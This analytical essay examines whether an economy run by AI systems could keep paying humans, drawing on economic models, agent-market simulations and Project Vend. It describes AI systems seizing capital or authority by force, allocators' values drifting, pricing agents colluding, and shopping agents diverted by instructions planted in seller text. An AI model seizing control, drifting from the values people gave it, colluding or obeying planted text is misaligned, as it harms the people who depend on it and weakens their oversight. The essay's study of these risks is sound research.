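# Whether an economy run by AI systems can stay stable while distributing resources to humans

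## The proposal and the meanings of stability

In an AI-run economy, AI systems make the decisions about production, investment and trade. People still make most of those decisions today, and most people of working age live on what they or their families earn. If AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply, people will need another way to get food, housing and everything else, and one suggestion is that the AI systems should provide it. Whether that could last is partly an economic question, since markets would have to keep running and the payments would have to continue. Because AI systems would be making the payments, it is also a question about alignment, the degree to which an AI system's goals agree with what people want.

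Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the suggestion in this form in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how the world might look if AI goes well. He assumes what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Most of the essay concerns medicine, poverty and government, and he asks how people would survive economically once AI does everything only in the last of its five main sections, "Work and meaning". He finds this question harder than what would give their lives meaning, and he calls the section's brevity "a sign of a lack of clear answers".

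### Comparative advantage, and where it gives out

Amodei expects most people to stay employed for a while. As long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, a person doing the other 10% gets far more done than before, so pay rises and the 10% expands until it employs almost everyone. Even when AI is better at the whole job, he thinks comparative advantage can keep people employed.

A person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other goods to produce it than someone else would. They can have this advantage even if they are worse at producing everything. Suppose Ana can bake 12 loaves or mend 6 shirts in an hour, while Ben can bake 2 loaves or mend 2 shirts. Ana is better at both, but she gives up 2 loaves for every shirt she mends, while Ben gives up only 1, so Ben has the comparative advantage in mending.

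Without trading, Ana might spend six hours of an eight-hour day baking and two mending, which gives her 72 loaves and 12 shirts. Ben might split his day evenly and get 8 of each. If Ben instead mends all day and sells 8 of his 16 shirts to Ana at 1.5 loaves each, he ends the day with 8 shirts and 12 loaves. Ana has to mend only 4 shirts herself, which takes 40 minutes, and she bakes 88 loaves in the remaining time. After paying Ben, she has 76 loaves and 12 shirts. Each of them has as many shirts as before and 4 more loaves.

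The gain from trade depends on how fast each of them does one task relative to the other, not on how fast they work overall. If Ana became a thousand times faster at both tasks, trading with Ben would still leave her 4 loaves better off. But she would now bake 12,000 loaves an hour, so she could bake those 4 loaves in 1.2 seconds. If handing over the shirts and checking Ben's stitching took longer than that, she would do her own mending.

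In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that comparative advantage will not protect people indefinitely. If AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, he writes, even tiny transaction costs could make trade not worth it, and wages may be very low even where people have something to offer. In 2024 he had argued less precisely that AI would eventually become so broadly effective and so cheap that the logic of comparative advantage would no longer apply. But that logic applies as long as AI's productivity relative to people's differs between tasks. His later argument is better because he accepts that gains from trade exist and claims only that they may be too small to justify trading, or too small to live on.

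According to Amodei (2024), two things could delay that point. People may keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. People and AI systems may also need different inputs. AI systems need compute (the processing power of chips and data centres), which Ben's mending does not use.

### The suggestion itself

Amodei writes that once wages fail, the current economic setup will no longer make sense, and society will have to discuss how to organise the economy. He says civilisation has come through changes of this size before, from hunting and gathering to farming, then to feudalism, then to industry. He suspects the answer will be something new and strange that nobody has yet imagined well, and he offers some candidates.

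One of them is "a capitalist economy of AI systems". These systems would give resources to people through a "secondary economy", based on "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Their judgement would be "ultimately derived from human values". He expects people to receive huge amounts because the whole economy would be huge.

The proposal has two layers. In one, AI systems produce, invest and trade with each other under more or less ordinary capitalist rules. In the other, some AI systems act as allocators, deciding how much people receive and for what, by a standard we can call the reward rule. These rewards would differ from pay because the allocators would not need what they were rewarding. If they did, people could sell it to them, and the problem of wages would not have arisen.

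Amodei gives the idea only one sentence, so it would be unfair to read it as a plan. He does not say who owns the AI systems, whether the profits belong to the systems themselves, or whether people could overrule an allocator. "Derived from human values" could mean that developers instil the values once, in training, or that people keep checking and correcting them.

He lists three other possibilities. A large universal basic income (UBI), meaning a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, might be enough, though he suspects it would be only a small part of a solution. The economy might run on Whuffie points, a reputation-based currency from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. Or people might turn out to be economically valuable after all, in a way that the usual models don't capture. *What will remain for people to do* makes a fuller case for that last possibility.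 Besides comparative advantage, it points to tasks that people would prefer not to automate and tasks where they want a human to exercise moral judgement.

Amodei warns that all of these solutions have "tons of possible problems" and that nobody can know whether they make sense without a lot of experimentation. He adds that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible.

### What he has added since

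In the economic parts of two later essays, Amodei leaves AI allocators aside and writes mostly about companies and governments. The January 2026 essay lists remedies for lost work: better data on displacement, steering firms toward doing more with the same staff, philanthropy, and progressive taxation, which might target AI companies in particular. He also thinks companies may be able to keep paying employees long after they stop producing economic value in the traditional sense. He regards all these measures as ways to gain time. He expects that AI will eventually be able to do everything, and hopes that by then it can help "restructure markets in ways that work for everyone". This is the closest he comes to the 2024 idea, but here AI helps redesign the economy rather than distributing resources itself.

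Amodei argues in the same essay that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. That need gives people leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side wants or to make the other side worse off. He worries that the implicit social contract may stop working if the economy no longer needs them. He is thinking of leverage over very rich people, but people who depended on AI allocators would be short of leverage in the same way.

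By June the emphasis was on the state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, with a UBI that governments could fund through taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and he also mentions universal capital accounts. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, groups possible US government responses by whether unemployment reaches roughly 5%, 10% or unprecedented levels. For the worst case, the company lists basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing, but says it is "less certain about the right answers". Anthropic has also committed 5% of its own shares to a "public benefit fund", according to Mint's *Safety net cue*.

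The later proposals mostly concern the transition, so they don't amount to a withdrawal of the 2024 suggestion, which is about what comes afterward. But its author has not developed the suggestion either.

### Where people's income would come from

People can get an income in three ways. They can sell their work for wages. They can own something that earns, such as shares, land or machines. Or they can receive transfers, resources that reach them without their selling work or owning an asset. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey by three economists, write the disposable income of a population as

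$$\text{income} = wH\,(1-\tau_H) \;+\; rK\,(1-\zeta_K)(1-\tau_K) \;+\; p_{AI}AI\,(1-\zeta_{AI})(1-\tau_{AI}) \;+\; T$$

Here $wH$ is wages, the wage rate times the amount of human cognitive work. Income from ownership consists of $rK$, the rent on physical capital (which includes robots and compute), and $p_{AI}AI$, the earnings of AI services. $T$ is transfers, such as a UBI. The $\tau$ terms are tax rates. Each $\zeta$ is the fraction of capital or AI whose proceeds go to somebody outside the population. In the basic model these outsiders are foreign owners, but Growiec and colleagues observe that the domestic distribution of income is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the money.

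They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Once it arrives, they expect the labour share, the part of total income paid for human work, to fall toward zero. They expect the share going to physical capital to rise toward one, because AI software can spread to all existing hardware, making hardware the bottleneck.

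In the scenarios so far, people still own the AI. In a further scenario, which Growiec and colleagues call a dual human–TAI (transformative AI) economy, autonomous systems administer the proceeds of AI services themselves. Managers might grant them this authority under pressure to raise profits and market share, or the systems might take it by force. They could operate through legal personhood, through human "puppets", or outside the law. As long as the systems respect human property, both they and people accumulate capital, but the human share of the total shrinks toward zero. In the equation, $\zeta_{AI}$ and then $\zeta_K$ approach one while the labour share approaches zero. People need not become poorer in absolute terms, but they could receive much of the growth only through $T$. Amodei's suggestion is meant for roughly this situation.

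In the survey's last scenario, the TAI economy, AI systems disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital, either because of conflict over energy, land or minerals or for some other reason. The AI then sets human incomes, "potentially at zero", and redistributive policy becomes irrelevant. All the survey's policy analysis assumes that humanity avoids this scenario.

### Who decides the transfers

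Amodei's suggestion differs from a UBI funded by taxes on AI firms in who controls the payments, though the monthly amount might look the same. The AI systems would set the amount and choose what to pay for, whereas a UBI is set by a legislature that voters can replace, even if AI systems run every factory. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work) describes two standard answers to mass unemployment: governments adopt something like a UBI, or an aligned superintelligence soon brings plenty for everyone. Amodei's suggestion falls somewhere between the two because it provides regular payments, as a UBI does, but depends on the AI being aligned, as the second answer does.

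The suggestion is harder to distinguish from an AI takeover. In the TAI economy, too, AI systems control what the economy produces and decide what people get. Growiec and colleagues stress that people might get nothing, and Amodei hopes they will get an enormous amount, but a larger amount does not make it a different kind of arrangement. The difference must lie in how the AI systems got their authority and whose values they apply. On the natural reading of Amodei's version, people hand over the decision and supply the standard for making it, whereas in a takeover AI systems seize the decision and apply whatever standard they happen to have. That difference is clear at the handover but could fade afterwards, because people who have granted an authority they cannot take back have no more recourse than people who lost it by force.

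### Three meanings of stability

Stability could mean that AI systems keep producing, investing and trading, and that the markets between them keep functioning. The TAI economy could be stable in this sense even if human incomes were zero.

Stability could also mean that the transfers continue at a level people can live on. The level may be the easier part. Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. At 15%, an economy grows a hundredfold in about 33 years, and 1% of its output then equals its entire output at the start. A very small share could therefore be generous, although AI systems would also bid for land and energy, and people would have to pay the resulting prices. A stricter test is whether people end up at least as well off as before advanced AI, the pre-AI baseline. Continuity is more demanding, because someone with no wages and no assets cannot get through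 a year without payments, even if the average over the century is high.

The remaining meaning concerns the values behind the transfers, and requires the reward rule to keep matching what people would endorse. Suppose the allocators begin by rewarding people for raising children, learning things and looking after their neighbours, but through many small adjustments come to reward whatever makes people easy to predict. Production and transfers could both be stable, and payments could even rise the whole time, while the arrangement turned into something nobody chose. Freezing the rule on the day of the handover would not solve this, because people's own values change and the rule would gradually stop matching them.

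The transfers depend on production, but how far they depend on the AI systems' values is less clear. An AI system might pay people because it cares about them, because they have leverage over it, or because a law binds it. In the last two cases, the payments could survive a change in its values for as long as the leverage or the law held. Amodei's sentence includes neither and rests the transfers on the allocators' judgement alone, so nothing else in the arrangement would keep the payments coming if that judgement drifted far enough.

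## Whether markets run by AI agents keep working

An AI-run economy can keep transferring resources to humans only while it keeps producing output. In today's markets, people do most of the work of comparing suppliers, agreeing prices, signing for deliveries and going to court when a delivery never comes. In an AI-run economy, software agents would do this work, usually dealing with other software agents.

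*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, sketches how such trades might work. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and each has an AI assistant that knows its user's preferences and pending errands. The assistants bid, and if one user cares less about this booking, her assistant can give way in return for digital currency, which it can later spend on something she wants more.

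Payments can also run down a chain. If one agent sells a market report for 100, pays a second agent 40 for the analysis, and the second pays a third 15 for the data, they keep 60, 25 and 15 respectively. Each can earn more by doing its part better or more cheaply, and none needs to understand the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to specialise in this way if credit for the final result passes back down the chain.

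Trade also involves promises, which are of little use if nobody can enforce them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey by a legal scholar and an economist, point out that courts need to know who the parties are, and that AI agents have no legal identity. One remedy is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could not foresee, and an agent told to "go make $1 million" could do many things its owner could not foresee. The alternative is to treat agents as the law treats corporations, with assets in their own name that a court can seize. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents more independence, with their own identities and digital wallets, so that they can own assets and make binding agreements through code on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party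 controls.

The firms could do without human managers too. Economists have long asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything, and most of their answers concern human limits. People pass on information slowly, and many would rather not work, so someone has to watch them. Hadfield and Koh observe that neither limit seems to apply to AI agents, which can exchange information almost instantly and which designers could in principle build without any wish to shirk. They describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy shifts quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate everywhere as the cost of keeping different skills in one firm falls. So Amodei's capitalist economy of AI systems might consist of a handful of enormous firms, with most of their dealings going on inside them, rather than many competing traders.

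### Who buys the output

A common objection is that an economy run by AI systems would run out of customers, because workers who are replaced can't buy what firms make. In *When AIs become consumers*, an opinion piece, Rushkoff (2025) recalls that even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. According to Rushkoff, who dislikes the idea, technology billionaires answer that companies will sell energy, memory and processing power to AI agents, which will earn the money by doing jobs for other companies.

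If an AI agent buys electricity to do a job for a company, the company has to pay for the job, and it has to get that money from somebody. The chain of payments must eventually reach a buyer who isn't just passing the cost on. That buyer can be a household buying something to consume, or a firm investing in more machines and buildings for itself. Investment can therefore take the place of household spending.

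In a hypothetical economy with no government or foreign trade, firms sell 100 of output a year. They pay households 60 in wages and 20 in dividends, and households spend all 80. The firms spend the other 20 on replacing worn-out machines. Sales are therefore 80 + 20 = 100, which is enough for the firms to make the same payments the next year.

Now suppose AI systems take over the work and the firms, so wages stop, and that dividends to people stop too. The firms take in 100, transfer 5 to people and spend 95 on power stations, chip factories and robots. People spend their 5, so sales are still 100. The economy produces as much as before, but human consumption has fallen from 80 to 5, the amount the firms transfer.

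| | People's consumption | Firms' investment | Output sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI takes over | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Transfer of 5, firms invest the rest | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| No transfer, firms invest everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Transfer of 5, firms want to invest only 30 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The investment also makes the economy grow. Suppose machines worth 400 produced the original 100, and a twentieth of them wear out each year. Spending 95 replaces the lost 20 and adds 75. If output rises in proportion to the stock of machines, it reaches 118.75 the next year. If people always receive 5% of output, their consumption would grow by 18.75% a year. It would still take a little over 16 years to return to 80, and longer if land, energy or minerals ran short.

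The objection about customers is right in one case, the table's last row. If the firms can find only 30 worth of things they want to build, sales drop to 35 and much of the economy stands idle. That could easily happen during a transition, because a bakery can't be turned into a chip factory. It could also last, because today's firms mostly build factories in the expectation that someone will eventually consume what the factories help to make. An AI firm that counts on household sales will stop investing when households stop buying, but one that wants more compute or more growth for its own sake doesn't need consumers.

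Firms could restore their sales by paying people to shop, but as a group they would gain nothing unless busier factories made them want to invest more. With investment at 30, a transfer of 70 would bring sales back to 100. The firms would get their 70 back, but they would have given up goods worth 70 and would still have the same 30 worth of new machines. The need for customers is therefore a weak reason to expect AI firms to support people.

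Hadfield and Koh report a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that takes the replacement of human demand to its limit. AI in this model can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one, and the market can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, so that all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. This contradicts a standard theorem, according to which competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. The result depends on the difficulty of telling the machines apart, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that busy markets can coexist with no human consumption at all. (Whether competition would also weed out AI systems that give resources away is a separate matter.)

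### Knowing what to make

An economy can sell everything it makes and still make the wrong things. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to decide what to make exists only in pieces, scattered among people who see local conditions firsthand. A central planner cannot collect it, partly because much of it concerns temporary circumstances. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

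Economists call the planner's difficulty the socialist calculation problem, and Amodei is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve it. In a footnote he compares the economy to a chaotic system whose complexity must be managed in a mostly decentralised way. The footnote also gives a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who says that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to hold enough centralised knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. Brynjolfsson suggests this might require revising Hayek's view about who has the best local knowledge.

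Such companies may well know as much as Brynjolfsson says, but they learn it inside a market. Walmart can see that a shopper chose one brand over another at a given price, with her own money, when she could have gone to a different shop. It also buys its stock from suppliers at prices it did not set alone. A planner with all of Walmart's records and no market would know in detail what people wanted last year, but that knowledge would become outdated.

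Markets among AI systems avoid the part of Hayek's problem that concerns production. The agents running a mine and a smelter each have information about their own operation, and the price of metal coordinates their decisions. If a few giant firms absorb the mines and smelters, some of the problem returns inside those firms, though they would have far better means of handling it than any planner Hayek had in mind.

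Learning what people want is harder. In the example above, household spending falls from 80% of sales to 5%. People's wants would then hardly affect the price of electricity, which would mostly reflect what data centres will pay. People's purchases would still show whether they prefer bread or rice if the transfers came as money, but not if the AI systems delivered parcels of goods instead.

Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can fully specify their preferences to an AI shopping assistant, so the assistant will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Each mistake hurts the user slightly, but if assistants tend to err in the same direction, they also distort prices. Suppose half of all assistants buy slightly too many oats and half buy slightly too few. In a large market, the errors cancel and the price of oats stays about right. But if every assistant buys slightly too many, the price rises and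 farmers use land to grow more oats than people want.

Small errors in how AI agents represent people could outweigh the benefit of a much wider search. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which each person has an AI clone that searches for a partner among an unlimited number of other people's clones. Each clone represents its person slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter for a good match, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones. The model is about matching people, but what people want when they shop also has many dimensions.

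Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, raises the problem that AI systems that recommend and persuade can help create the wants they then satisfy, so people's choices stop being independent evidence of what is good for them. Better guesses about what people want would not solve this. An AI-run economy could score very well at giving people what they choose because it had made their choices easy to satisfy.

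Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way for prices to keep reflecting what people want. Each user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their assistants would bid for shared resources such as compute or access to data, bidding more for what the user wants more. They admit that more capable assistants might bid more cleverly, and that people who have no assistant, or don't want one, would need another way to express their preferences.

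### What agents have done in trials

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, is the largest of the market experiments described here. It simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. One version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one had 100 and 300. A customer might want tacos and a particular drink from a restaurant with parking and live music. The customer's agent had to find businesses, ask what they offered and choose one. The businesses' agents did not know the customers' budgets.

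Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $V$ is twice the average price of the items wanted, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If a meal costs $20 on average, an agent that finds it for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. If it pays $18 and the restaurant has no parking, it scores −18.

Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the highest possible total score when the search tool gave agents the three best matches for each request. Scores were lower with a more ordinary search, in which agents wrote their own queries and paged through lists of ten. The stronger models still did better than picking at random among restaurants with the right menu, or picking the cheapest of them without checking for parking or music.

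Total welfare fell when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

The agents also accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and setting, and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the resulting advantage of answering quickly at 10- to 30-fold. Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if later ones are no better. But if buyers always do it, sellers gain more from replying faster than from lowering prices, and prices then carry less of the information that Hayek relied on.

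Some businesses in the simulation cheated by using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text written as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and the planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business.

These results are about matching. The simulation supplied every customer's wants completely and correctly, so it leaves out the difficulty of learning them. The market is also static, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody learns from earlier trades. In a real market, buyers' agents might learn that they do better by waiting, or sellers might learn that they do better by acting quickly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

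Project Vend used real goods and real money, but only one shop. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Its instructions, reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make profits, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, but the shop did badly as a business.

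For a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better tools, including a way to collect payment before ordering. It also added a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder. The business added machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, according to a chart caption reposted by MarketNews. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the manager, because Anthropic kept changing several things at once.

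The unofficial site learn-anthropic.pages.dev lists some of Claudius's mistakes, which were odder than a human shopkeeper's. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When staff were choosing a name for the AI manager, Claudius mistook this for an election and nearly gave one of them the job before somebody stepped in.

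Small trials like these are better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If agents accept the first offer in a market of 400 participants, there is no obvious reason why they would stop in a market of 400 million. We learn less from a success, because the surrounding human economy provided the wholesalers, banks, stable currency and salaried customers that Claudius depended on. No agent in either trial built a factory or lent to another agent, so the central step in the demand argument, in which AI firms' investment replaces household spending, remains theoretical.

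### Sellers that learn to collude

Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Fish and colleagues (2024) in which independent AI agents, acting as sellers in repeated price-setting games, reached prices above the competitive level. They also cite real-world evidence from Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

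Prices can stay high without any agreement between sellers, as a small example shows. Two sellers each pay 6 per unit for an item, and each round 100 customers will buy one for up to 10. If both sellers charge 10, they split the customers and each earns 50 × 4 = 200 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 9 gets all the customers and earns 300 in that round. If the other seller responds by charging 6 from then on, neither makes any further profit. Staying at 10 earns 400 over two rounds, so an agent that has learned to expect this response will keep its price at 10.

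Learning agents can also reach collusive outcomes by accident. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on trading algorithms in a simulated financial market. An algorithm that trades aggressively and loses money through bad luck wrongly learns to avoid aggressive trading, so it never gets the results that would correct the error. When all the algorithms have learned to trade cautiously, they all profit. Abada and Lambin (2023) found that forcing pricing algorithms to keep experimenting pushes prices back toward the competitive level.

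AI agents may also be able to read each other's source code before they make a deal. Tennenholtz (2004) showed that programs that can do this can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Reading each other's code would help traders who have no court to rely on, but it would help colluding sellers just as much.

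AI shoppers, however, should push prices down, because they can check many more sellers than a person would. Ichihashi and Smolin (2023) also model an assistant that deliberately skews its recommendations to make a monopolist charge less. But AI shoppers have to compare offers to lower prices this way, and in Bansal and colleagues' simulation they mostly didn't.

Collusion would reduce what people can buy with their transfers, but it would not stop production. If sellers raised the prices of consumer goods by a quarter, a transfer of 5 would buy only what 4 bought before.

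### Many copies of one mistake

A greater danger to production is that many agents fail together. Hadfield and Koh note that firms may use copies of the same agent, whose errors would not average out. Suppose 1,000 purchasing agents each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the rest can cover for them. If they are copies with a shared flaw, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, but a food supply can cope with losing ten agents a day and can't cope with losing all 1,000 at once.

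Speed makes this worse. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in roughly 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall deeper. The algorithms involved were far simpler than today's agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people could not react in time to a similar collapse among AI agents.

As a remedy, they propose a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets for AI agents that is partly walled off from the economy people live in. For example, agents might use a separate currency, with people overseeing its exchange into ordinary money, so that a crash in the agents' markets would do less damage outside them. They expect that without deliberate effort, agents will join the existing economy, because keeping them apart would take coordination that no single company or government can impose.

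Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. If people live on transfers from AI systems, a large flow of resources has to cross the boundary between the agent economy and the human one all the time, so closing it during a crash would protect people's savings but cut off their income. A reserve outside the agent markets, large enough to pay everyone for some months, would ease that conflict, but someone other than the trading agents would have to build it up beforehand and control it.

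## What human work earns when AI can do every task

People would need less from AI allocators if their own work still earned them a living. Their pay would depend largely on what it would cost employers to use AI instead. Nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than it costs to have an AI system keep the same books. If she charges less than that, hiring her saves the employer money, mainly on compute.

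*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses this reasoning to model the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, though the amount may be so large that nobody would want to use it. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

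He divides work into bottlenecks and supplementary work. Bottlenecks, such as producing energy or doing science, have to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size while everything else grows. AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with an economy that grows forever. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

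$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big)$$

Here $Q$ is AI compute, $A$ is the output that one unit of compute produces, and $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$. The term $c_s$ is the compute it would take to replace one of them at the task that needs the most compute. Each person with skill $s$ adds $A c_s$ to output, which is also their wage in a competitive market.

Suppose an AI system needs 5 units of compute to replace a bookkeeper, and a unit of compute earns $10,000 a year wherever firms use it. Her wage would then be $50,000 a year. If she asked for $60,000, her employer would rent the compute instead. If she were earning $40,000, another employer would offer her more, because hiring her frees compute that earns $50,000 a year.

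Supplementary work that stays entirely human pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it. Wages are that low because so many people are available to do the work, so firms hire them instead of using AI.

Better AI doesn't necessarily lower the bookkeeper's wage. If new algorithms halved the compute needed for every task, replacing her would take only 2.5 units, but each unit would produce twice as much and earn $20,000, so her wage would still be $50,000. Similarly, Ben still gained from trading with Ana after she became a thousand times faster at both baking and mending. The bookkeeper's wage would fall if AI improved more at bookkeeping than at other work.

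### A falling share and a falling wage

Suppose the economy has 100 such bookkeepers and 2,000 units of compute. The bookkeepers do as much work as another 500 units would, so output is $25 million. Their wages total $5 million, or 20% of output. If compute grows to 49,500 units, output rises to $500 million. Each bookkeeper earns as much as before, but their total wages are now 1% of output.

For the real economy, we can compare AI compute with the compute equivalent of the whole workforce. Restrepo values human work at between $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second per person, a range that draws on estimates of what a brain does. For 4 billion workers, that gives the following ceilings on the labour share once AI can do everything:

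| AI compute (operations a second) | Labour share at most, if a worker equals $10^{15}$ | Labour share at most, if a worker equals $10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 80% | almost 100% |
| $10^{26}$ | 4% | 98% |
| $10^{28}$ | 0.04% | 29% |
| $10^{30}$ | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

The low figure of $10^{15}$ is an assumption, and the table shows how much depends on it. An AI system might also need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work. But a higher figure only postpones the fall. Raising it from $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ delays the fall by ten doublings of AI compute. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach $10^{54}$.

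He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which equals their wages. If markets already arrange production so that no reshuffling could raise output, the move can't raise output, so those wages must be at least as high as what the group produces in the zone.

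If this is right, people as a group could live without transfers, although some would earn less than before. But Restrepo points out that the argument assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that wages and land income combined would still rise. But land income could account for the entire rise, which would do little for a worker who rents her home.

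### When one essential task still needs people

Growiec and colleagues approach the same question by asking which input holds the economy back. They write output as

$$Y = F\big(K,\,G(H, AI)\big)$$

where $K$ and $H$ are again physical capital and human cognitive work, and $AI$ is the work of AI systems. As an example they give

$$Y=\big(aK^{\theta}+(1-a)S^{\theta}\big)^{1/\theta},\qquad S=\big(\beta H^{\omega}+(1-\beta)AI^{\omega}\big)^{1/\omega}$$

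$S$ is all the thinking that directs the machines, and $a$ and $\beta$ are weights between 0 and 1. $\theta$ is assumed to be negative, so plenty of machines can't make up for a lack of thinking, or the reverse. How far AI can replace people depends on $\omega$. If it is negative, AI is a tool that still needs people. If it is between 0 and 1, AI can do all the essential tasks alone. If it is 1, human work and AI work are perfect substitutes.

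The next table gives the human share of income from cognitive work, with total human pay in brackets. I assume equal weights ($\beta = 1/2$) and one unit of human work. Pay is in units of $S$, whose price I assume stays constant.

| AI work per unit of human work | AI as a tool (ω = −1) | Imperfect substitute (ω = 1/2) | Perfect substitute (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% (0.5) | 50% (0.5) | 50% (0.5) |
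| 9 | 90% (1.6) | 25% (1.0) | 10% (0.5) |
| 81 | 99% (2.0) | 10% (2.5) | 1% (0.5) |

As long as AI is a tool, more of it makes human work relatively scarcer, so people's share of income rises. Growiec and colleagues conclude that in the long run a constant share of income would go to physical capital and the rest to people, while the share going to AI services would shrink to zero. They reach the same limit when AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, because people then move into the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. The labour share therefore lasts unless AI can do every essential task without people, in which case it falls to zero.

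The right-hand column matches Restrepo's result: people's share shrinks while their pay stays constant. In the middle column, their share falls from 50% to 10% while their pay rises fivefold. Pay can rise this way only if human work contributes something that more AI can't fully imitate, even though the economy could manage without it.

### Scarce compute and scarce energy

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) is perhaps the best-known case for optimism. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that readers had missed this condition.

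He thinks compute could be that limit. In his example, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200. The compute should still go to engineering, and the human should see the patient. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people stay in work because time limits them while compute limits AI.

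With Smith's figures, Restrepo's ceiling on the doctor's pay is $400 for the appointment. She does a fifth of what the AI system would do, so replacing her would take a fifth of the gigaflop, which would earn $400 in engineering. If she charged more, it would be cheaper to take that compute away from engineering and let the AI system see the patient.

Smith and Restrepo disagree about whether the ceiling on human pay rises. Smith says that a richer society has more to spend on AI's best uses, so the value of compute climbs without limit and human pay can climb with it. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, because doubling the inputs only doubles the output. I think Restrepo is right about that case, and that Smith's conclusion requires better technology as well as more compute. In Restrepo's extended model, AI also does science, and scientific progress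 multiplies what both compute and people produce. His equation therefore implies that wages keep rising while labour's share of income still goes to zero.

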